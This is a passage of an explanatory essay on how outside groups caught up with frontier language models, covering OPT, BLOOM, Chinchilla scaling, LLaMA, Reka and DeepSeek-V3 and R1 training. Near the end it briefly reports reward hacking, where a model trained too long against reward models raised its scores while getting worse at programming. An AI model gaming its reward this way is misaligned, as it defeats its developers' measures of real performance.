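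Published scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, also vary. OpenCodePapers' list, *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, gives 39.7% for the original GPT-3 and 39.1% for BLOOM, each from a different paper. Other papers give GPT-3 43.9%, just below GLM-130B's score. BLOOM was therefore either about level with GPT-3 or nearly five points behind. BLOOM was also designed to be multilingual, so a lower score in English would partly reflect that choice.

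OPT and GLM-130B seem to have come close to the original GPT-3, and BLOOM was probably somewhat worse in English. The large gap that users noticed was mostly between these models and OpenAI's later ones.

### Yang's list of causes

The natural language processing researcher Jingfeng Yang took a harsher view in his essay *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, dated 12 February 2023. He counts a model as a failure if it is roughly as large as GPT-3 or larger but does not match the scores in the GPT-3 paper. By this standard, he considers Google's PaLM a success, and OPT and BLOOM failures "to some extent".

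Yang puts training data first among the reasons the open copies fell short. OpenAI and Google had each trained a classifier, a small program that tells good text from bad, to discard low-quality web pages, but Meta and BigScience had not. Yang also thinks that OPT's data still contained many duplicates, which encourage a model to memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. Meta had removed documents that overlapped by 95% or more, so copies with less overlap would have stayed in. He thinks BLOOM's data included too much academic text and too little general web text.

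He also compares the size of each collection with the amount of text each model processed in training:

| Model | Tokens in the collection | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 780 billion | 770 billion |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion |

OPT's training was therefore long enough by GPT-3's standard. But Meta had to reuse text from a small collection, while OpenAI had more text than it needed and could favour the better parts.

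His other causes concern the training run. OPT used FP16, and its engineers repeatedly changed settings during training. BLOOM kept a normalisation step that it may no longer have needed. Google trained PaLM in bfloat16 and dealt with loss spikes by going back about 100 steps and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of text.

Yang did not sort these causes by the kind of knowledge that was missing, but most of them are easy to place:

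| Cause | What outsiders could have known | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | OpenAI had outlined its method but kept the details and data private | Partly published, partly withheld |
| Remaining duplicates | Methods for removing them were public | Published |
| Small or narrow collection | OpenAI had published the size and make-up of GPT-3's data | Published, though gathering the text took work |
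| FP16 | Bfloat16 was public, and Meta's chips supported it | Published |
| BLOOM's extra step | BigScience knew it had a cost, but nobody had tested whether a bfloat16 run needed it | Not yet discovered |
| Mid-run changes | Papers could not say when to intervene in a particular run | Mostly tacit |

The data causes also involve tacit skill. A strict filter removes bad text but makes the collection less varied, and Yang warns builders to be careful about this trade-off. They have to decide how strict to be, usually by training small models on different mixtures.

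His diagnosis has two main problems. He defines failure by the scores in the original GPT-3 paper, but he writes that by "GPT-3" he mostly means the latest version of GPT-3.5, and he supports his case with users' impressions of OpenAI's current service. Some of the gap he is trying to explain may therefore come from OpenAI's instruction tuning. He notes that instruction-tuned versions of OPT and BLOOM were also much worse than OpenAI's, but this comparison mixes differences in pretraining with differences in tuning.

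He also has no controlled test to show which causes mattered most. PaLM differs from OPT in nearly everything he lists, but also in scale. By the usual rule of thumb, Google trained PaLM with 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. That alone could have made PaLM better. It is especially hard to tell whether mid-run changes hurt a model, because engineers make them when a run is already in trouble.

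### The Chinchilla scaling rule

Yang expected that the public could eventually reproduce GPT-3 by trying many settings, but thought even one more attempt at OPT's scale was too expensive. A cheaper way already existed. In March 2022, after Meta had finished training OPT, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. DeepMind trained over 400 models for the study, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

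In one experiment they fixed the compute at nine different levels and varied the size of the model at each. At every level, the loss was lowest at a middle size. Smaller models could not make full use of the text, and larger ones used up the compute before they had processed enough of it. As the compute increased, the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 3.2 times as many of each.

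Developers had been following a different rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020. For ten times the compute, it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the error to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower gradually during training. The earlier study used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through. A model measured this way has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, which distorted the estimate of how much extra text helps.

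DeepMind then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. GPT-3 had 1.7. If a developer uses 20 tokens for each parameter, the formula for training compute becomes 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters². GPT-3's compute would then have been best spent on a model of this size:

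parameters = √(3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion

This model would have needed about a trillion tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects many people to use a model may prefer a smaller one trained on even more text, because it is cheaper to run.

### LLaMA

Meta did this with LLaMA, a family of four models that it released in February 2023, the same month as Yang's essay. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beats GPT-3 on most tests.

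DeepMind's work makes this plausible. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that predicts the loss from the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from the limited amount of training text.

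| | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 77 |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Loss from limited size | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The formula predicts almost the same loss for GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B, although LLaMA-13B used only a quarter of the compute. About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. These figures are rough, because DeepMind fitted the constants to its own data, and its other two methods give slightly different answers.

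LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3's published scores on nine of 11 tests of common sense, reading and knowledge, but five of the nine leads were three points or less. On MMLU, for example, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. Meta ran LLaMA's tests itself, as it had for OPT, and such small leads could depend on how the testers set up each task. The result is clearer for the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, which beat GPT-3 on all 11 tests and scored 63.4% on MMLU. It used about 1.7 times GPT-3's training compute.

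Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available text, and they prepared it much as Yang thought OPT's builders should have. About 82% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For most of this they used existing software to remove duplicate lines and low-quality pages. They then trained a classifier to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest. They also removed books that overlapped by more than 90%. They trained the model on most of the text only once.

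LLaMA's design came largely from other groups' papers. The LLaMA paper credits GPT-3 for the position of the normalisation step, PaLM for the SwiGLU layers and EleutherAI for the rotary encoding.

Still, LLaMA's builders had experience to draw on as well as published papers. They thank Zhang and Stephen Roller, two of OPT's lead authors, for help with removing duplicate data, and three other colleagues for help with training stability. They also had plenty of computing time for experiments. Meta used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, and the four final runs took only 1.8 million of those. If the chips were busy throughout, about three-quarters of that time went into trials and other preparation.

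### A lag of 33 months

The first successful open model was released about 23 months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020 if OPT counts as a success, and about 33 months after if only LLaMA does. GLM-130B, which finished training after 26 months, could arguably count too. LLaMA is an emulation, since Meta was no longer trying to rebuild GPT-3.

By January 2022, Meta's engineers could already keep a training run going, though with difficulty. They then changed the data and the ratio of training text to parameters. The ten extra months were not mainly spent learning to keep a run going, so the longer lag doesn't show that tacit know-how was a bigger barrier.

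The Chinchilla rule explains how Meta could overtake GPT-3 with a much smaller model, but not why OPT fell short of GPT-3, since those two models had the same number of parameters and processed the same amount of text. Data preparation is a more likely cause, though the troubled training run may also have hurt OPT. OpenAI had not been keeping the rule secret, since GPT-3 itself was far from the best ratio of text to parameters. The rule was first published 22 months after GPT-3, and LLaMA followed 11 months later.

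The rule also made some hard-won skill less necessary. BigScience had struggled to stabilise a model nearly as wide as GPT-3, whereas LLaMA-13B is less than half as wide. Touvron and colleagues report no divergences, but they give thanks for help with stability, which suggests that training was not trouble-free.

Given a trillion tokens of well-filtered text and a rule that nobody had yet published, EleutherAI might have matched GPT-3 on the chips it already had. Meta needed 135,168 chip-hours to train LLaMA-13B. The same training would have taken EleutherAI's 96 A100s 59 days at Meta's speed, or about 104 days at the speed the volunteers reached with GPT-NeoX-20B, which they trained for 76 days.

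## Reka and other start-ups founded by people who left large laboratories

LLaMA's builders could ask colleagues who had trained OPT-175B for help. People who leave a large laboratory to start a company keep their experience but lose access to its chips, code and internal documents. Their first models therefore give some idea of how much a laboratory's ability depends on its staff and how much on those resources.

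Reka, founded by researchers from Google and Meta, is the best-documented example. Its chief scientist, Yi Tay, had spent just over three years at Google, where he helped lead the design of PaLM 2. His March 2024 blog post, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, describes training models without Google's support.

### Reka's first year

Tay said in the Latent Space podcast episode *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* that he left Google around the end of March 2023. Reka raised $58 million that June. It released Reka Flash, which has 21 billion parameters, in February 2024 and its largest model, Reka Core, in April. Flash came out about 11 months after Tay left Google and Core about 13 months after, or a few months more counting from late 2022, when his co-founders were already planning the company.

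Reka had about 20 employees, of whom three to five worked on pretraining. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that at its peak the company rented about 2,500 A100s and 2,500 H100s, the A100's successor.

Reka Core came close to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. It scored 83.2% on MMLU to GPT-4's 86.4%, and the two were within half a point of each other on tests of arithmetic, programming and graduate-level science. Reka reported these figures itself and took GPT-4's scores, which were for an older version, from other publications. But Core also came seventh on LMSYS, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between anonymous models. According to Tay's *Returning to Google DeepMind* (2024), this met the company's goal of beating the early versions of GPT-4.

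Reka was short of chips for most of 2023. More than 90% of its computing power arrived in mid-December, about two months before it released Flash and four months before it released Core. Flash has 21 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as GPT-3. The run used several hundred H100s for several weeks. If the run started when the new chips arrived, the team had almost no time to learn by trial and error at full size.

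For much of the time before December, Reka had 500 A100s, enough to train Flash in about four months at 40% utilisation, though Tay recalled "sitting around" while the rest of the order was delayed. When the new chips came, he said, they were "mostly broken", so the team had to spend part of the short time before Flash and Core getting them to work.

### Rented clusters

Tay had expected to calculate how large a model he could train from the number of chips, but the hardware was so unreliable that his estimates were thrown off. Some clusters were passable, with annoying problems that an engineer could fix in a few hours, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. Cables and chips were faulty, and some file systems were so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out. One colleague copying a large dataset could slow everybody's training. Some providers deleted checkpoints by accident.

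Ormazabal and colleagues give the average number of machine failures a week at four unnamed providers:

| Provider | Chips in use | Failures a week at first | Failures a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | More than 20 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 100 | More than 30 | 3 |
| D | 300 | Not given | 2 |

At the rate Meta's machines failed while training OPT-175B, a 2,000-chip cluster would have had roughly 24 failures a week. Provider A's cluster failed about that often when Reka first got it and much less often later. Provider C's cluster had more than four failures a day with only 100 chips.

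Ormazabal and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal whether earlier customers had used a cluster for large training runs, because those customers would have found many of the bad machines. On other clusters, Reka had to find the bad machines itself and send them back for repair, and a single one could stop the whole job. Tay says a customer can hardly tell in advance which kind of cluster it will get. The team's skill helped it recover faster, through better monitoring and checkpointing and its own file system, but could not have prevented the failures.

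### What stayed at Google

At Google, Tay once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. He suspects that a good hardware team had shielded him from problems. Google's systems had also let him reach his files from anywhere. At Reka, somebody had to set up each cluster separately and move terabytes of data between clusters.

Tay also missed Google's code. One of his favourite libraries was Mesh TensorFlow, which had given EleutherAI's volunteers so much trouble. Reka chose PyTorch, a popular free alternative, because Google's libraries had little support outside the company and colleagues who had never worked there would have found them difficult. Tay thought most outside code was clearly worse than Google's. With some of it, he had to write a converter just to split a model across the chips in a different way, which he was used to doing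 without extra work. He also struggled in his first months with everyday programming tools such as git and Docker.

Tay had been one of Google's leading model builders, but outside Google he was in some ways a beginner. Google had embedded a good deal of its skill in machines, software and support staff, as Collins describes, and Tay could not take these with him. Reka spent months replacing them but still trained Core within about a year.

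### Runs chosen on instinct

Large laboratories usually settle a model's design in stages. In Tay's example, they try many versions with 1 billion parameters, then scale the best ones up to 8 billion, 64 billion and 300 billion. Reka lacked the chips for this. It ran a few small, short trials, changed many things at once and relied on what Tay calls "gut feeling and instinct". AI researchers call this a "Yolo" run, from "you only live once".

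Jason Wei, a former colleague of Tay's who had moved to OpenAI, said in a comment quoted by Latent Space that such runs ought to fail, because a single bad setting can ruin one and nobody is likely to guess them all correctly. Yet he had several times seen someone at OpenAI succeed on the first or second try. He did not know how they did it, and his best guess was intuition built up over many years of experiments. Such intuition would closely resemble the skill of Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride but cannot explain how.

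Tay gives the same explanation for Reka. His team knew from experience roughly where to look, so they had far fewer combinations to try. He was confident that they could reach a target in a few attempts, though he was not sure beforehand how good a given model would be.

Some of this experience is easy to put into words, such as which published designs work well. Reka's models used SwiGLU layers and rotary encoding, and Tay had compared many such designs at Google. He said that for a long time only Google's researchers cited the SwiGLU paper, though SwiGLU worked well in his own tests. The idea was public, but outsiders did not know it was one of the few worth adopting. LLaMA had used both features by the time Reka started, so this advantage had mostly gone.

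Reka's choice of learning rate is harder to state as a rule. Ormazabal and colleagues report very few loss spikes despite "very aggressive learning rates", even for models much larger than Flash. Meta also set a high rate for OPT-175B, but that run kept diverging. Reka trained in bfloat16 and used a newer design, so its engineers' judgement is only one possible reason for the difference.

Selection is also a problem, because founders whose instincts fail them seldom write about it, and Tay admits that the runs "fortunately turned out well". Some of what the team remembered may also not have been tacit knowledge. Google had kept PaLM 2's size and architectural details private, and someone who had worked on it would know experimental results that outsiders had never seen. Such results are withheld rather than tacit knowledge, even when former employees carry them in memory.

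Tay went back to Google DeepMind in late 2024, after a year and a half away, and wrote in *2025 introspections* (2025) that he was happy to have its "legendary infrastructure" again. Reka raised another $110 million in July 2025 at a valuation of over $1 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal*, 2025). In June 2026 it announced a merger with Moonvalley, whose researchers had worked on video generation, and said the combined company would build models for the physical world, including robots (Reka, 2026). The move may reflect the cost of keeping up with much richer laboratories, or just a more promising market.

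### Anthropic, Mistral and xAI

Other former insiders were about as quick. The table lists each company's first public model that roughly matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. These comparisons rest largely on the developers' own tests.

| Start-up | Start | Model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 8 |
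| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 8 |
| Reka | March 2023 | Reka Flash, February 2024 | 11 |

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, according to a podcast from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Several of them, including Dario Amodei, had worked on GPT-3. Their 26 months greatly overstate how long they took to learn, because GPT-3.5 did not exist when they started and Anthropic had a strong model well before it offered one to the public. It published results for a 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021, within its first year, and an instruction-tuned model of that size came near the top of Stanford's tests in 2022.

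Mistral's three founders had helped write the papers that made smaller models competitive. Arthur Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla study, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix co-wrote the LLaMA paper. Elon Musk staffed xAI with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. He registered the company in March 2023 but announced it in July, so measuring from the announcement would halve its apparent development time.

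These times are consistent with tacit know-how moving with people. EleutherAI's volunteers needed a year and a half to reach 20 billion parameters, but they had only 96 donated chips and started before LLaMA's recipe was public. Famous founders also attract money. Reka raised its $58 million before it had released a model, so its founders' experience helped pay for chips as well as saving trial runs. DeepSeek is a better comparison because it was well funded but hired mostly young graduates from Chinese universities.

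### What insiders say protects a laboratory

In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman*, asked the OpenAI co-founder whether skill at post-training keeps rivals out. Schulman called it "something of a moat". He said the operation is complex and takes many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". If the knowledge is organisational, each person holds only part of it, and a rival would have to hire a whole group to get it. He also thought that smaller companies could catch up "to a large extent" by training on another company's outputs or using its model as a judge. Schulman moved to Anthropic three months later.

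Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025 that many of the industry's algorithmic discoveries are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Someone can take such a secret by copying the code, without learning a skill. The formula BigScience used for its starting parameters shows that something so short can save months, though that formula was already public.

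Both men stood to gain from being believed. A competitive advantage based on skill was good news for OpenAI's investors, and Amodei was asking the American government to help protect companies like his from Chinese espionage. He gave no example of a $100 million secret. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, even a well-kept secret would quickly lose much of its value, because a method that saves a rival $100 million now might save it only $25 million a year later.

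### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies have started suing over what their former engineers know. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and weak legal protection for AI outside trade secret law. Some of the disputes have little to do with training models, such as Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI, which concerns consumer devices.

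xAI's case is closer to the subject. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, and a month later it sued OpenAI, which had tried to recruit him. It alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood and had sought secrets behind Grok 4 from him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

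The judge dismissed an amended version of xAI's suit against OpenAI for good in June. Li had made a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. Her main reason, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), was that asking candidates about their past work is routine. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate case against him was still active that month.

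American law therefore makes roughly the same distinction as that between tacit and withheld knowledge. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler, a litigator, says that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing its trade secrets, and that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used its secrets. A company may hire a rival's engineers for their judgement about learning rates, but it takes a legal risk if it uses files they bring with them.

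## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023. Unlike the start-ups founded by former insiders, DeepSeek hired mostly from Chinese universities. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, published its parameters and described the method. OpenAI had first shown o1 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. By comparison, outsiders had needed 23 to 33 months to match GPT-3 with an open model.

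But the 130 days leave out most of DeepSeek's work. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model the company released in December 2024, and most of the computing and engineering went into V3.

### A mixture of experts

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, 257 small networks, called experts, take the place of one large network. One expert processes every token. A routing step scores the other 256 for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. This design is a mixture of experts. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

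6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. If every token had used all of V3's parameters, training it would have taken 18 times as much compute as it did.

The difficulty is keeping the experts equally busy. The routing step tends to favour a few of them, which then get most of the training and score even higher. The experts also sit on different chips, so chips with little-used experts are idle until the overloaded ones finish. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

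DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the program adds to the expert's score when it picks the eight. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert with a score of 0.62 and an underused one with 0.60 compete for the last place. If the scores stay the same, the gap shrinks by 0.002 a step, and the underused expert gets the token after 11 steps. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the program still weights their outputs by the original scores. V3 also kept an extremely small penalty.

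DeepSeek had tried this on small models first. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which appeared four months before V3, describes tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In one comparison, the busiest expert had 94% more work than average when the model was trained with the usual penalty, and 3% more when it was trained with the biases. The two models predicted text about equally well.

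### Eight-bit arithmetic

Most of V3's multiplications used FP8, a format with eight bits per number: one for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. In theory, FP8 multiplications run twice as fast as bfloat16 ones. But FP8 can represent only the even numbers between 16 and 32, and its range is much narrower than bfloat16's. Meta and BigScience had already struggled with the range of a 16-bit format.

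Engineers normally fit a large table of numbers into FP8 by multiplying every number by the same scaling factor, chosen so that the largest just fits. A single very large number then pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 activations and each block of 128 × 128 parameters, so an outlier affected only the numbers in its own group or block.

DeepSeek's engineers found that their chips added up 8-bit (FP8) products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%, so they moved the running total into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the embedding and the attention calculation, in 16 or 32 bits.

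To check the method, DeepSeek trained two models similar to DeepSeek-V2 and its smaller version on about a trillion tokens each. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with bfloat16. V2 uses 21 billion parameters for each token, so the larger test run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40% of GPT-3's training compute, which few groups could afford for a check.

### Slow links between chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This especially slows a mixture-of-experts model, since each token has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication would have taken about as long as computation, leaving the chips idle roughly half the time.

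Their solution, DualPipe, is a schedule that feeds text into both ends of the line of chips. Each chip then has two pieces of work at different stages and processes one while the data for the other is travelling. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote their own communication code, which occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. They report that, as a result, nearly all communication took place while the chips were calculating.

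The published figures imply that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, which is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit maximum and about 17% of its 8-bit maximum. Meta reached about 35% with OPT-175B, not counting repeated calculations. DeepSeek's utilisation was therefore ordinary, though its engineers achieved it with slower links between chips and a design that needs much more communication. Most of the saving came from using only 37 billion parameters per token.

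### No rollbacks

DeepSeek says V3's training had no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and never had to be rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's engineers had rolled back repeatedly three years before. DeepSeek's wording allows for spikes that went away by themselves, and it did not publish a logbook that outsiders could check.

V3's peak learning rate was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times GPT-3's, so the engineers did not get this result by training cautiously. They set the typical size of the random starting parameters to 0.006, the value BigScience had used for its 104-billion-parameter trials. The two formulas BigScience considered would give 0.0075 and 0.0068 for a model of V3's width. DeepSeek had also used 0.006 for its small load-balancing models, so it was probably the company's usual setting, which had worked before.

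V3's training ran smoothly, as we would expect with practised engineers, but we can't tell from this how much of the improvement over earlier runs came from DeepSeek's own skill. By 2024 any team could also read about the failures of 2021 and 2022 and choose better number formats and more stable designs.

### What the $5.6 million covers

| Part of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
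|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took about 54 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total excludes salaries, earlier research and all trials of designs, methods and data. If total compute was three times that of the final run, as Cottier assumed for GPT-3, V3's computing would have cost about $17 million, but DeepSeek has not given the real figure. The post-training line also leaves out the cost of making an early R1 model, which produced some of V3's training data.

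### A year of practice

V3 and R1 combined several methods that DeepSeek had published over the previous year:

| Published | Work | What V3 or R1 reused |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | Many small experts, plus one that processes every token |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | A compressed record of earlier text, and many minor settings |
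| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Training the model to fill gaps in the middle of a text |
| August 2024 | Load-balancing study | Biases that keep the experts equally busy |

The compressed record turned out to be useful for R1. To generate a new token, a model uses numbers it has stored for every earlier token. An ordinary attention design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576. A reasoning model generates very long answers, and its reinforcement learning requires millions of them, so reducing the resources needed to generate text also reduces those needed for training.

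DeepSeek's engineers had also written their own training software, HAI-LLM, instead of building on Nvidia's Megatron-LM as most of GPT-3's followers had. By late 2024 they had been using it to train large mixture-of-experts models for about a year. Measuring DeepSeek's lag from o1 leaves out this earlier work.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed rivals what kind of training to try. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It described the resulting behaviour, such as correcting mistakes and trying a different approach, and included several examples. Two graphs showed accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rising steadily with more reinforcement learning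 and with more time spent on each answer.

OpenAI withheld o1's training algorithm, training questions, grading method and size. It also showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Outsiders therefore could not collect the full reasoning and train a model on it. But they now had good evidence that reinforcement learning on long reasoning was worth the expense.

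On 20 November, 69 days after the announcement, DeepSeek opened a preview called R1-Lite to the public and said it performed about as well as o1-preview, the early version of o1, on mathematics tests. The company did not explain how the model worked until January.

### R1-Zero: training on right and wrong answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, shows the central idea in its simplest form. The team took V3 as it was after pretraining and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning. A round of training has five steps:

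1. The program gives the model a question with a checkable answer and asks it to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. The model writes 16 separate answers to the question.
3. Fixed rules grade them. In mathematics, a final answer that matches the known one earns 1 and any other earns 0. For programming problems, the program runs the code on test cases. A second reward is for using the required format.
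4. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
5. It changes the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Steps 4 and 5 are the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so the format reward makes no difference, and four of them are correct. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6. On an easier question with 12 correct answers, a correct one gets only +0.6 and a wrong one gets −1.7. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the most influence. If all 16 answers are right or all wrong, every reward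 equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method therefore works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds. V3 initially scored 15.6% on AIME, or two to three correct answers in every 16 on average. Guo and colleagues had first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully and repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

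GRPO simplifies PPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training. PPO needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. In the team's comparison, PPO worked nearly as well with one setting at 1.0, but much worse at 0.95, the default in most free software. A newcomer who trusted the default might have concluded that the whole approach was weak.

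R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers. The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues say this behaviour emerged without anyone teaching it.

The rewards did not specifically encourage the model to check its work, but V3's pretraining text already contained many worked solutions, so the habit did not have to arise from the rewards alone. Human decisions during the run also mattered. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word "wait" became common around the same time.

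### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and was poor at general tasks such as writing. The team therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from pretrained V3.

The team first built the "cold-start" data, a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the correct ones. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned V3 on these examples.

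The second stage was more reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The team added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance in a separate test.

For the third stage, the team had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned pretrained V3 on the whole collection. (The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead describes this fine-tuning as continuing from the second-stage model.)

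The fourth stage combined reasoning questions with general requests. Fixed rules can't grade responses to requests such as writing a poem, so the team trained reward models to score helpfulness and safety. It used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training a model can learn to get higher scores without improving. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

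The table shows the effect of each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges answers to general requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
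| After stage 3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

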